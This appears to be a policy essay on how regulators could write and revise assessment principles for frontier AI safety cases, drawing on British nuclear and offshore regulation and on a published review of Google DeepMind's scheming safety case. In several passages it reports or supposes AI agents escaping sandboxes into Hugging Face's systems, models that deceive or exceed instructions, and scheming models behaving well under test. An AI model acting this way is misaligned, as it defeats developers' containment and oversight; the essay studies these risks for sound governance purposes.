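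Without a legal test, developers write their own, and a standard that the regulated company can revise gives a regulator a poor basis for rejecting its safety case. Under the EU code, risk must be acceptable, but each signatory sets the criteria. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with what it calls High capability. OpenAI was rewriting that framework by August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

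*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) explains that these frameworks mostly use a model's capabilities as a proxy for risk. A company sets a capability threshold at which a model would be too dangerous without further protection, and promises to add the protection or stop if a model reaches it. Pistillo collects complaints that these thresholds are too vague to check, such as OpenAI's "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, which reasonable observers could interpret differently. He also cites British government advice that observers with the same information should be able to agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Following that advice would help assessors to be consistent, but it wouldn't ensure that the threshold is low enough.

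Homewood and colleagues note that some companies, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have deployed. One company's careless release can then make a similarly risky release by another company acceptable. By contrast, a nuclear operator must keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) even if other plants are badly run.

The drafters of assessment principles cannot supply the missing test of acceptable risk, because choosing one is as political as setting ONR's risk figures was. They can at least require every safety case to include the claimed level of risk and who decided it was acceptable. An assessor would then know whether the rule she was applying came from a legislature or from the company she was assessing.

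### Practice that changes within months

The EU code has a rough equivalent of relevant good practice. Signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often mean adopting at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. This is more demanding than ONR's standard and harder to assess against, because the assessor has to keep up with the state of the art. She cannot infer it from what most developers do, since CSET judges the code's minimum standard to be far beyond current industry practice.

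Events in 2026 show how quickly an accepted practice can fail. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. The same month, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had relied on sandboxes (isolated computing environments) to contain the agents. It now considers sandboxing alone inadequate for highly capable models, and thinks developers should train frontier models with no live internet access. In June, an assessor who compared a safety case with normal practice would probably have accepted much weaker containment than this.

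Developers do not yet share a measure of capability either. For its proposed thresholds, OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other tests. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The published values also come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. In September the company called for standards that would create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Such definitions would be useful, and the request suggests that they do not yet exist.

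### Assessors with enough knowledge and access

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) think developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. They argue that regulators could use such explanations only if governments appointed a body that can receive safety cases securely and gave it the expertise to review them.

Few people have all the skills this takes. Homewood and colleagues consider accounting firms, AI evaluation firms, security auditors and law firms as possible reviewers. Their middle option pairs one of the four largest accounting firms with an evaluation firm, and their most ambitious pairs the accounting firm with domain experts. The pairing makes sense because an accountant knows how to test whether a company followed a procedure but may not recognise a badly designed test of a model. Homewood and colleagues found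 no practical guidance on how to conduct even the simpler compliance review.

Reviewers need access as much as skill. A reviewer given only "structural" information, such as published policies and organisation charts, can confirm that a safety committee exists. She needs internal reports and interviews with staff to learn whether the committee saw the worst test results, and access to the monitoring systems or the code to check those results herself. The Commission can require much of this by law, but a voluntary reviewer gets only what the developer chooses to share. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case, for example, had to guess at basic facts.

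Developers have a reason to be careful about giving reviewers access. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, someone at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later used it to reach data stored by the bank Capital One. Reviewers of frontier models might see details that would help someone steal the models. Secure reading rooms and logs of which files each reviewer opens reduce this risk, so it is a better reason to control access than to refuse it.

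### What developers have promised

Anthropic's 2025 policy promised an "affirmative case" that would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. Under the third version of the policy, the company issues risk reports, the first of which was 104 pages long. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the new policy, notes that the report informs release decisions but does not automatically determine them.

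OpenAI made its most detailed statement on 28 September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argues that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". It doubts that such cases can yet match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

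The guidelines in the post cover technical safeguards, the running of the project, and investigations when a model misbehaves. Some are specific enough to check. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes proposals to store records of the agents' activity in a form that nobody can alter, and to set up an alarm that alerts a person on call and automatically pauses the run. Under the guidelines, developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which training stops. The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment.

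Mowshowitz, an independent writer on AI, thinks OpenAI would be far ahead of current practice if it carried out everything on the list, but he doubts that this would be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He wants an attempt at misconduct to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. He notes that the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist approve a run, and would like the board and members of the technical staff to have a veto too.

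A more basic gap for an assessor is that the list specifies safeguards a safety case should include but no claim about risk that they should establish. A developer could keep unalterable records, install the alarm and collect all the signatures, and the assessor would still not know how likely the run was to cause serious harm. By 18 November OpenAI was writing that it had "introduced new processes such as safety cases". Either its documentation had improved a great deal in seven weeks or the company had begun to use the term more loosely, so an assessor should ask to see the argument before accepting that a document is a safety case.

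### Whether developers can make strong cases

Advocates of safety cases expect developers to get better at writing them with practice. Buhl and colleagues think developers can already produce rudimentary cases from their existing safety frameworks, although cases for future systems will probably require research breakthroughs. Pistillo proposes that companies write cases at several points in a model's development and revise their safety policies based on what they learn. On this view, early guidance gives developers a standard to practise with before the risks become extreme.

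Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, doubts that the practice will lead to strong cases in time. In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates that companies have a less than 20% chance of making such cases for AI that outperforms top human experts, if they build it within four years. A high-assurance case would have to show that the company's total risk of causing an existential catastrophe over its lifetime was very low, perhaps below 0.25%.

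Greenblatt sees two main obstacles. The company would have to protect the model from theft by the most capable states, which experts widely consider very difficult, and it would have to deal with scheming. If all the evidence turned out well, which he thinks has around a 15% chance of happening, he could imagine lowering his estimate of the chance of scheming to about 3%. To get from 3% to 0.25%, the company would need further evidence favouring safety by about 13 to 1. It might try to show that monitoring and restrictions would contain a scheming model, but Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that even a tenfold reduction this way would be infeasible at a cost the company could bear.

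Earlier AI systems could speed up the research. Greenblatt optimistically assumes one year of work at three times the normal pace and another at ten times, then halves the benefit to account for delays and other losses. This leaves about six extra years of progress. Five of them come from the faster systems, and the developer would first have to show that those systems were not sabotaging the work.

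These figures are the judgements of one researcher, Greenblatt, who says that estimates of scheming depend heavily on prior beliefs. The figures also depend on the bar, which he set at 0.25% as his guess at what typical moral views would accept, though he has some sympathy for 1%. With a bar of 1%, the developer starting from 3% would need evidence of only about 3 to 1. So whether a strong case is feasible depends partly on a number that no government has set. Loosening the bar would help less with the security problem, since Greenblatt expects even a 5% case to require protection against the most capable states.

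Joshua Clymer, who co-wrote an early paper on AI safety cases, is more optimistic about some of the risks. In replies published in *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, he says companies could already give high assurance against misuse of their models for chemical and biological weapons, and he cites Anthropic's safeguards, which held up under thousands of hours of attack by fairly skilled contractors. He doesn't expect high assurance against extinction-level threats from vastly superhuman AI for at least five years. He thinks a developer could become more than 90% confident, or even 95%, by having each trusted system vouch for a slightly more capable successor. But 95% confidence leaves a 5% doubt, which is twenty times Greenblatt's limit, so the two disagree less than they first seem to. Both leave room for useful cases about narrower harms.

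Greenblatt also predicts that no company will hold back on its own just because it cannot make a high-assurance case. He wrote in January 2025 that few companies had publicly suggested it might be good to slow down, and that almost none showed much interest in coordination. Both observations are now out of date. In 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, and the planned standards authority is a form of coordination.

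Greenblatt's prediction has still held so far. He expected companies to accept short delays but refuse the pause of many years that he thinks a high-assurance case would take. None of the pauses in 2026 came near that length. If developers go ahead whatever a safety case shows, an assessor's verdict is only advice. But Greenblatt says that someone much more optimistic about regulation could reach a different view of the work. The objection is strongest against voluntary safety cases and much weaker where the Commission can restrict a model.

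### Whether arguing for safety distorts the evidence

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Greenblatt also worries that a researcher whose task is to argue that a model is safe will look less hard for signs that it is unsafe. This objection would apply even if strong safety cases were feasible. He proposes that companies instead publish reports compiling the evidence on current and near-future catastrophic risk.

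The Nimrod case is a precedent. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the accident review, lists "prior assumptions of safety" among the failings of the military safety cases of the time, along with obscure language and missing input from operators. He calls the result "paper safety", a large number of documents declaring an unsafe aircraft safe. His review recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases".

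Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt has rediscovered an old debate in safety engineering, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. They say a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, so the search for hazards comes before the argument. This is a good description of how developers should write safety cases, but it does not show that a company under commercial pressure will write them that way. The Nimrod's safety case also came from an industry with established methods for finding hazards.

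Calling the document a risk report instead of a safety case may not help much either, because a company that wants to release a model has the same reason to play down danger in both. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that some risks are conspicuously missing from Anthropic's first risk report, and proposes a section on risks not considered, which an assessor would want in either document.

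As a compromise, Greenblatt suggests that developers could include a safety case in the risk report, where others would criticise it, and should admit when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety. Assessment guidance should therefore require the evidence against the claim as well as the argument for it, and reviewers should rate an honest admission of doubt above a weak argument. Working on safety cases may also improve people's thinking. It led Clymer to worry about failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to happen in use.

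### Whether AI has enough engineering behind it

*Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases* quotes another group of sceptics, Lucas Teixeira and colleagues, who think the lack of a mature basic science is holding back substantive AI safety cases. ONR's principles, by contrast, draw on decades of experience with materials, cooling systems and human error. Laboratory tests can set a temperature limit for a fuel tube, but nobody can yet derive a similar limit for when a model begins to deceive its developer.

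AI safety cases also have to deal with opponents that, unlike a fuel tube, can react to safeguards and tests. A thief may adapt to a safeguard, and a scheming model may behave well during a test. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields, and that experts have found practical difficulties in extending the safety case method to security.

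Feakins and colleagues nevertheless think the basic method applies to any technology. The developer identifies hazards, assesses and controls them, sets an acceptable level of risk and documents the result. Much of ONR's chapter on safety cases supports this view. For example, its rule that the responsible managers must own the case does not depend on reactor physics. But there is no AI equivalent of ONR's engineering chapter for a regulator to copy.

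The claim that early guidance builds good practice has only indirect support. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, but those auditors already knew what good work looked like. AI assessors often do not, so developers could just as easily learn to produce whatever early guidance specifies, even if it is not good practice. A principle that developers should explain how their tests could have missed a dangerous ability would have been as useful after the Hugging Face attack as before it, whereas detailed expectations for sandboxes written in June 2026 would have needed rewriting by August.

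## Choosing how detailed the guidance is and how often it changes

Guidance that leaves out details such as sandbox specifications would last longer but give assessors less help with individual cases. For example, the principle that containment should be adequate will never go out of date, but it will not help an assessor decide whether a particular developer's sandbox is adequate. Regulators in other fields have balanced durability and detail in different ways.

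### One criterion in five versions

Every safety case has to identify hazards, so the wording on hazards shows how much each regulator leaves to its assessors. ONR covers hazards in its draft principles and its guide on safety cases. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) covers them for offshore oil and gas installations in its *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, a set of 36 principles issued in 2006. The draft British principles for self-driving vehicles, which National Law Review reproduces, also include one on hazards.

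Reviewers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission use a Standard Review Plan, which lists acceptance criteria for each part of a licence application. For accidents in which a reactor loses coolant, the criteria include a long-standing temperature limit from federal regulations.

| Guidance | What it asks for | What the assessor still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| ONR, draft principles | "effective understanding and control of the hazards" | What counts as effective |
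| ONR, safety case guide | Analysis that identifies "all the significant plant faults", with their likelihoods and consequences | Which faults are significant |
| HSE, offshore principles | A systematic process to find "all reasonably foreseeable major accident hazards" | What was foreseeable, and whether the process could have missed something |
| Draft principles for self-driving vehicles | Vehicles that "predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively" | What evidence would show that a vehicle does this |
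| US Standard Review Plan | A calculated fuel tube temperature of no more than 2,200°F (1,204°C) | Whether the calculation is sound |

The American criterion is the easiest to apply, because experiments on fuel tubes allowed the drafters to decide in advance what temperature is too high. A British inspector has to judge the dutyholder's proposed limit as well as the calculation. A more specific criterion moves a decision from the assessor to the drafter, which helps only if the drafter knows the answer.

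HSE's guidance is specific without setting numbers. Under its principle on management systems, it lists 18 elements, such as control of change and the investigation of incidents, and warns that a case without them "is unlikely to demonstrate that the system is adequate". A company can still explain why an element does not apply to it, but the assessor does not have to prove that the omission is dangerous. HSE also does not allow a safety case to merely refer to other documents for particulars that are integral to it.

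An AI regulator could adopt both a list of topics for the safety case to address and a rule on the form it takes. The list might include who can halt a training run and how the developer records incidents. The rule on form would stop a developer from supporting its central claim with an internal report that the assessor never sees. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, relies heavily on such lists. It gives topics different degrees of obligation but doesn't set a pass mark for the vehicle.

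HSE supplements its offshore principles with the more detailed *Safety Case Topic Specialist Assessment Templates and Guidance*, which contains separate guides for specialists in subjects such as diving and electrical control. ONR's TAGs play the same role. Brookes-Mann (2017), in *UK Nuclear Safety Cases*, likens them to HSE's manual for assessing safety reports from major-hazard sites. He also compares a company that bases its procedures on the TAGs to a student who prepares for an exam with the mark scheme. The company gets a sense of what ONR expects to see, but may lose sight of the larger purpose.

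### Principles or hard standards

In a 2024 paper on AI safety cases, Clymer and colleagues proposed turning the subjective criteria for judging a case into hard standards. For example, an assessor might check whether a developer had tried a set number of attacks, rather than judge whether its testing was thorough. Feakins and colleagues object that hard standards are static, whereas a safety case should change with the system it describes. They do not want regulators to treat one case's arguments as a template and then turn that template into rules.

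Experience in the nuclear industry gives the proposal some support. Brookes-Mann describes more than a dozen licensed companies, each with its own interpretation of ONR's principles. Established companies can draw on safety cases that ONR has already approved, and their risk assessment methods have become fairly similar. Newer companies work mainly from published guidance and cannot be sure their approach is acceptable until they submit a case. He compares this to taking a driving test after reading only the Highway Code, and suggests an approved code of practice for nuclear safety cases. AI developers are in a worse position than the newer nuclear companies because there is no stock of approved frontier cases for anyone to learn from.

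However, Brookes-Mann says codes of practice are effective where many plants have broadly similar jobs and hazards. Frontier models come from a few companies, and their hazards change as their abilities grow.

One of his examples also shows the limits of a fixed number. When ONR assessed the design of the EPR, a large pressurised-water reactor, the designers' analysis showed that the control and instrumentation systems met the relevant numerical criteria for the risk of failure. ONR still objected that the systems were too complex and too alike. They would have passed a purely numerical standard. Similarly, a developer could complete a required 10,000 attacks on its model and learn little if they were all variations on one trick. But the vagueness of the principles also caused problems for the EPR's designers, who learned what ONR wanted only after they had done the work.

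Feakins and colleagues are right that a standard cannot replace the argument. Their objection is weaker against fixed criteria for individual pieces of evidence, because goal-setting regimes already include such criteria. British nuclear operators, for example, must keep radiation doses within statutory limits and still argue the rest of the safety case. An AI developer could likewise have to report every failed test but remain free to choose how it argues for safety.

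In 2024 Jonas Schuett and several co-authors recommended that governments start regulating frontier AI with high-level principles, closely oversee how developers comply, and quickly build up their regulators' expertise. They thought the regime would probably become more rule-based over time. This approach is sensible as long as knowledge accumulates, but a new generation of models can make a rule obsolete just as regulators have gained confidence in it.

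British regulators have also made rules and guidance less specific after decades of experience. The offshore regulations of 2005 dropped the specific requirements for quantitative risk assessment, which estimates the likelihood and consequences of accidents numerically. HSE now puts more weight on judging what kind of risk assessment is necessary, and says that this does not lower the standard of demonstration. ONR is merging specialised principles into broader ones, partly to avoid what it calls "unintended prescription" in its consultation document. An AI regulator therefore needs a way to withdraw rules as well as add them.

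A regulator could turn a flexible criterion into a fixed rule once its assessors have applied it to several cases and kept reaching the same answer. It should record the cases and the reasoning so that later assessors can tell when the rule no longer fits. A threshold for how persuasive or deceptive a model may be would not meet this condition yet. A requirement to give assessors complete test logs could be a fixed rule from the start, because the logs are useful whatever the model can do.

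### How ONR lost track of its own principles

According to ONR, it and its predecessors published editions of the SAPs in 1979, 1983, 1988, 1992, 2006 and 2014, at intervals of four to fourteen years. Trimble (2008), in *Background to and experience using the NII's new safety assessment principles*, reviewed how the 2006 edition had worked in its first year at nuclear chemical plants. An AI regulator should plan a similar review from the start, since its first edition will draw on far less experience than the 2006 SAPs did.

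The principles changed slowly even after a serious accident. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Britain's chief nuclear inspector found no significant gaps in the 2006 edition but recommended a review to incorporate the lessons learned. ONR completed the new edition in November 2014. ONR kept the 2006 identifiers and published a table cross-referencing the two editions, so readers could still trace a principle cited in an older safety case.

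Small changes caused more trouble. In an internal review of its guidance, ONR (2019) found that staff had revised the published 2014 edition eight times without changing its revision number. The reviewer noticed because a copy printed in 2014 had a different number of pages from the copy on the website. A comparison showed 545 changes, most of them insignificant. The cover was still marked Revision 0 and the revision history listed no amendments, although the text cited legislation from 2017.

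The reviewer then asked 15 inspectors about their copies. Ten had outdated paper copies, two had copies that appeared to be current, and three no longer kept one. None of the 15 knew that ONR had changed the text since 2014.

Inspectors used paper copies because some nuclear sites restrict phones and laptops, and because they could find passages quickly in copies with their own notes. ONR's predecessor, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, declared in the 2006 edition that only the website version was authorised, and every page of the 2014 edition had a similar warning. But an inspector who compared her copy's revision number with the website's would have concluded that her copy was current. The reviewer worried that ONR and a dutyholder would cite different texts with the same version number in meetings.

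The review rated ONR's control of its guidance as "limited" and called for an urgent correction. In January 2020 ONR issued Revision 1, with a table that listed the updated legal references and mentioned the typographical corrections.

The finding on the SAPs counts against the reviewer's further suggestion that an organisation's most important guidance is likely to be in the best condition because many people read it and notice errors. The SAPs were arguably ONR's most important publication, but 15 of the people who used them had missed every change. The less prominent TAGs were better controlled because staff kept a spreadsheet of review dates, reminded each guide's owner in advance and used a form to record who had checked a revision.

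But a review date does not guarantee a prompt revision. ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), an earlier version of its safety case guide, was due for review in December 2024, and the current guide came out in June 2026.

ONR updated that guide before the principles it supports, and the two now differ in substance. Fault analysis should still be "comprehensive and systematic" under the guide, but ONR has replaced that phrase with "suitable and sufficient" in the draft principles. If ONR keeps both wordings, a dutyholder and an inspector could each cite ONR for a different standard.

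### How quickly the models change

ONR had begun the latest revision of the SAPs by September 2025 and is due to publish it in December 2026, so the revision will take at least 15 months, including an eight-week public consultation. The Nuclear Industry Association (2026) lists several reasons for the revision, including new technology and a government-commissioned taskforce that wanted the guidance to become genuinely non-prescriptive again. ONR is open to revising the SAPs again soon afterwards to address matters it cannot settle in time.

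Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that models topping its capabilities index kept the lead for a median of about seven weeks. At that pace, a new model would probably take the lead before a consultation like ONR's closed.

The figure overstates how often guidance has to change. A new leading model may be only slightly better than the old one, and its developer's previous model may already have been close behind. Tests need replacing when models pass them easily, recognise them as tests or gain abilities the tests do not cover. That could happen several times in a year or not at all. But the lead changes too often for a regulator to hold a full consultation each time, so it has to decide beforehand which parts of its guidance can change without one.

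Frequent revision makes mistakes in document control more likely. ONR lost track of eight revisions spread over about four years. A regulator that changed its test settings every seven weeks would make eight revisions in just over a year.

### Three layers for AI

AI guidance could have three layers that change at different speeds, as containment of a model during testing illustrates. In its draft principle on defence in depth, ONR expects several barriers, as independent of each other as possible, so that if one fails the next compensates. The same idea works for a model that might try to leave its test environment.

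| Layer | What it contains | Example for containment | When and how it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | What a sound safety case shows, without naming methods or products | The failure of one barrier should not let the model act outside its permitted environment. | Review every five years, with full public consultation |
| Guides | How to examine one subject, with symptoms of weak cases | Check whether the sandbox and the network block share software, passwords or administrators. | Review every six months and after a serious incident, with a short consultation |
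| Test parameters | Settings, limits and test versions for current models | No live internet access, and a minimum length and number of runs in escape tests. | A new set for each generation of models, with published reasons |

July's attack on Hugging Face would not have required a change to the principle in this table, but it would have prompted an early review of the guide and a new set of parameters. The review intervals are proposals, and a regulator should adjust them after a year or two of use.

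How long a principle lasts depends partly on its vocabulary. In the draft SAPs, ONR has replaced "computer-based safety systems" with "programmable safety systems", because a system's reliability can depend on programmable chips as well as software. Terms such as "sandbox" and "language model" could become outdated even faster, so they belong in the guides.

Because "generation" is too vague to serve as a deadline, each set of parameters should name the most capable model on which the regulator has tried the tests, and should lapse for any model that clearly exceeds that model on agreed measures. Each set should also have an expiry date, so that old settings don't stay in force just because nobody replaced them. If a set lapses before its replacement is ready, the assessor can fall back on the guide and ask the developer to justify its own settings.

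Some changes to the guides cannot wait for consultation. HSE published an interim version of its offshore principles online in March 2004, two years before the final text. An AI regulator could publish interim amendments within days of an incident, provided each lapses after six months unless the regulator has consulted on it and confirmed it.

Revisions to the lowest layer also need a limit. Suppose the parameters allow a model to escape in 1 of 1,000 test runs, and a technical team raises the figure to 1 in 100 because the newest models keep failing. The team has increased the risk the regulator accepts, even if it calls the change a recalibration. Any change that raises the accepted level of risk should go through the same public consultation as a principle.

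### Keeping track of versions

AI assessors may have to use paper copies of the guidance, as ONR's inspectors did, because a developer may let them read sensitive files only in a secure room without a connected device. Every page should therefore carry a version number and an expiry date, so that assessors can tell when their copy has expired. The version number should change whenever the text does, even for a spelling correction. The regulator should log editorial and substantive changes separately, so that trivial corrections don't hide important changes. It should tell assessors directly about each substantive change and explain what they now need to do differently.

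A safety case should state which versions of the guidance the developer worked from, and the assessor's report should state which versions she applied. Later readers can then tell whether a disagreement was about the model or only about differences between versions of the guidance.

Each principle should keep its number permanently, and a withdrawn principle's number should not be reused. Staff also need a list of the guides that cite each principle, so they can check those guides whenever the principle changes. ONR found that its guidance cited documents that staff had since edited or replaced.

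The same review found that many of ONR's documents shared review dates, because ONR had written or refreshed them in batches. A new AI regulator will probably publish most of its guidance at once, so it should stagger the first reviews. It should also make errors easy to report. ONR had a "contact us" button on each page of its internal guidance system, but few staff knew what it was for.

### Cases under review when the guidance changes

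Offshore regulation offers a precedent for changing requirements while companies are working to them. HSE says the 2005 regulations replaced those of 1992 "subject to certain transitional arrangements". HSE also issued its revised assessment principles in March 2006, so companies could see how it would judge them before the regulations came into force on 6 April.

For AI, the versions of the guidance in force on the day a developer submits its case should normally govern the whole review. Otherwise a developer could complete every required test and learn a week before the decision that the results no longer count. But a developer that knows stricter tests are coming might rush to submit a thin case so that it is judged under the current ones. The regulator can discourage this by granting the protection only once the case is complete, and ending it after three months.

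A change that responds to a newly discovered danger should apply to open cases at once, but only on the affected points. Suppose a developer submits its case on 1 March under parameters that require eight-hour escape tests. On 20 March the regulator learns that another company's agents began probing their sandbox only on the second day, and it issues new parameters that require 72-hour tests. The assessor should ask for the longer tests, judge everything else under the old parameters and move the decision date if necessary.

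HSE's *Framework Diagram* (2022), which sets out the steps of an offshore assessment, requires the case manager and then the company to agree to any extension. An AI regulator should not need the developer's agreement when a new danger causes the delay. The European Commission's AI Office does not license models, so it has no decision date to postpone. It would have to ask for the longer tests while the developer remained free to release the model.

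Models already in use need a separate rule. ONR allows for plants built to earlier standards and asks what further improvements are reasonably practicable. Retesting a released model is much quicker than rebuilding part of a reactor, so its developer can have a short deadline, perhaps 60 days, to run the new tests and explain any shortfall. The regulator should require retesting only when a change responds to a serious weakness in the old tests. If every new set of parameters required it, a developer with several models in service would be retesting all of them every few weeks.

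## Writing the principles on scope and argument structure

Principles meant to last five years should address mistakes that a developer could make with any model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* is the best public source of examples, because the reviewers went through one frontier safety case step by step and published the faults they found.

### The case and its reviewers

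Google DeepMind's argument has two branches. The first is that severe harm would require both exceptional stealth and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running). This relies on published research and the company's own threat modelling. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two, which relies on five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness.

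The six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case. They had backgrounds in safety engineering, machine learning, AI evaluation and governance, though some had never worked on a safety case. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases that requires an explicit justification for each step and a search for defeaters. A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a claim or a step in the argument.

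The reviewers first read the case and wrote down their doubts separately, so that they would not influence one another. They then checked its scope and logic, modelled the system, worked out how it might cause severe harm, weighed the test results and wrote counter-cases, arguments that the case does not justify its conclusion. Throughout, they tried to show that the model was unsafe to deploy, to offset the developer's bias towards finding it safe.

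The reviewers worked almost entirely from public documents. They held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, although they did not know whether Google DeepMind had used the case to make one. Robin Bloomfield, who helped design the review, is one of the two creators of Assurance 2.0, so the reviewers' praise for the method is not independent. In an appendix, they report that many of their findings were already among the doubts from their first reading, and that more experienced members spotted more of them. An experienced assessor might therefore find most of these faults without the full procedure, as long as she knows what to ask.

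Google DeepMind, which had a chance to comment on a draft, does not appear to have published a reply.

### The decision and the harm

The reviewers listed 14 purposes the case might have served, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation. Google DeepMind's documents give mixed evidence on whether the case was used in the deployment decision. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cited it, which suggests that it was. But version 3.0 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) described its capability levels for misalignment as "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and set no criteria for accepting the risk. Two months later, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still called the approach exploratory.

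A safety case's purpose matters because the same document can be a good research paper and a poor justification for deploying a model. Publishing an argument with several unanswered doubts invites other researchers to work on them, but a manager who relies on that argument to give thousands of employees access to a model is taking a risk that nobody has measured.

Google DeepMind has since made the decision somewhat clearer. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness, with conditions for accepting the risk of a model that reaches it. However, the company promises a safety case only for models that reach one of its higher "critical" levels. It published this version ten days before the date on the review, so the change may be unrelated to the reviewers' criticism.

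The harm was as unclear as the purpose, because Google DeepMind gave examples of severe harm, such as cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, but no threshold. In a separate paper it described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left it to society to decide which harms qualify. The company is right not to settle this question for everyone, but a developer still has to adopt a threshold for the purposes of the case, because without one no assessor can tell what would count against the claim.

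When the reviewers wrote their own definition of a catastrophe, they consulted New York's RAISE Act, which by their account counts death or severe injury to more than 50 people, and a British government scale whose severe category starts at 101 deaths. They chose a threshold of more than 100 deaths. An accident that killed 70 people would therefore be a catastrophe under the New York law but too small to disprove a safety case written to the reviewers' definition.

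Google DeepMind also worded its main claim differently in different places. In the text it mostly wrote about severe harm through scheming, and in the abstract it called the models "almost certainly incapable" of it. In the diagram of the argument, it claimed that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", without mentioning scheming or saying "almost". The reviewers took the broader wording to be deliberate, on the assumption that human oversight would stop other kinds of harm too. An assessor would still need to know which version to test.

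### The system and its setting

The reviewers drew their own model of a deployed system to find out what the claim covered. Its 11 components included the language model, the people who set tasks and approve results, the software that divides a task into steps, a memory, access controls, tools, monitors and incident response. By their account, Google DeepMind's tests covered only the language model.

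The other components can supply abilities that the language model lacks. For example, a model might fail a test of situational awareness in a fresh session, but in daily use it could read notes from earlier sessions, or an engineer could paste security documents into its prompt. Software that splits a job into many small steps might also produce a harmful sequence in which no single step looks suspicious. The reviewers had no access to the deployed system, so they could not test whether these components would make Gemini 2.5 Pro dangerous. They did not have to show that, because the developer has to show that its tests apply to the system people use.

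In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) use the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehood" for a simplification that is inaccurate but true enough for its purpose. They want safety case writers to search for such simplifications and justify each one for the decision in hand. Google DeepMind's case relies on the simplification that a model either can scheme or cannot, which the reviewers noticed but did not pursue. That may be true enough for a model that fails nearly every test, but not for one that succeeds one time in five.

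How much proof an assessor should want depends on how the model will be used. A model that summarises papers for a few researchers can do limited damage, whereas one that edits Android's code could affect about 3.8 billion users, by the reviewers' figures. Google DeepMind's phrase "internal deployment" could cover both. To judge the case, the reviewers wanted to know which teams would use the model, for which tasks, with what access to tools and networks, and under what oversight. In the 2026 framework, the company applies its safeguards test to external deployment and "high-risk internal deployment", so an assessor now also needs to know which internal uses the company considers high-risk.

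A developer's customers also need this information. Barrett and colleagues reused Google DeepMind's case as one part of a safety case for a fictional robot maker, whose engineers want an AI agent to write product code. They had to withdraw the oversight assumption they had inherited from Google DeepMind's case. They conclude that customers would benefit from safety cases for the underlying models, which developers do not currently provide.

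### When the case stops being valid

Google DeepMind gave its case a rough lifetime, covering a model's "immediate successors" within four months. The reviewers objected that the company had not tied this limit to anything measurable. If the company gave the model long-term memory in the second week, the case would still have most of its four months left, even though one of the assumptions behind the tests would no longer hold.

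ONR expects a safety case to define any limits on its validity, including time periods, assumptions and other conditions, and the EU code has a similar requirement. Under a rule of this kind, Google DeepMind now reassesses a later version of a released model if the version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if the company believes this could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. An assessor can check the first condition against test scores, but the second depends on the company's opinion at the time. It would be better to list in advance which changes would require reassessment.

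Newer models can differ in their inclinations as well as their abilities. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes a notable increase in scheming-related reasoning from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3, though Gemini models misbehaved in only about 2–3% of the simulated scenarios. An argument like Google DeepMind's assumes that the model is misaligned and relies on its lack of ability, so the increase would not refute it. But the increase makes it more important that the model lacks that ability, which is a good reason to review the case early.

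Developers also need a plan for when a safety case expires. For the robot maker, Barrett and colleagues point to code the agent has already written into shipped robots. Switching off the agent would not remove that code.

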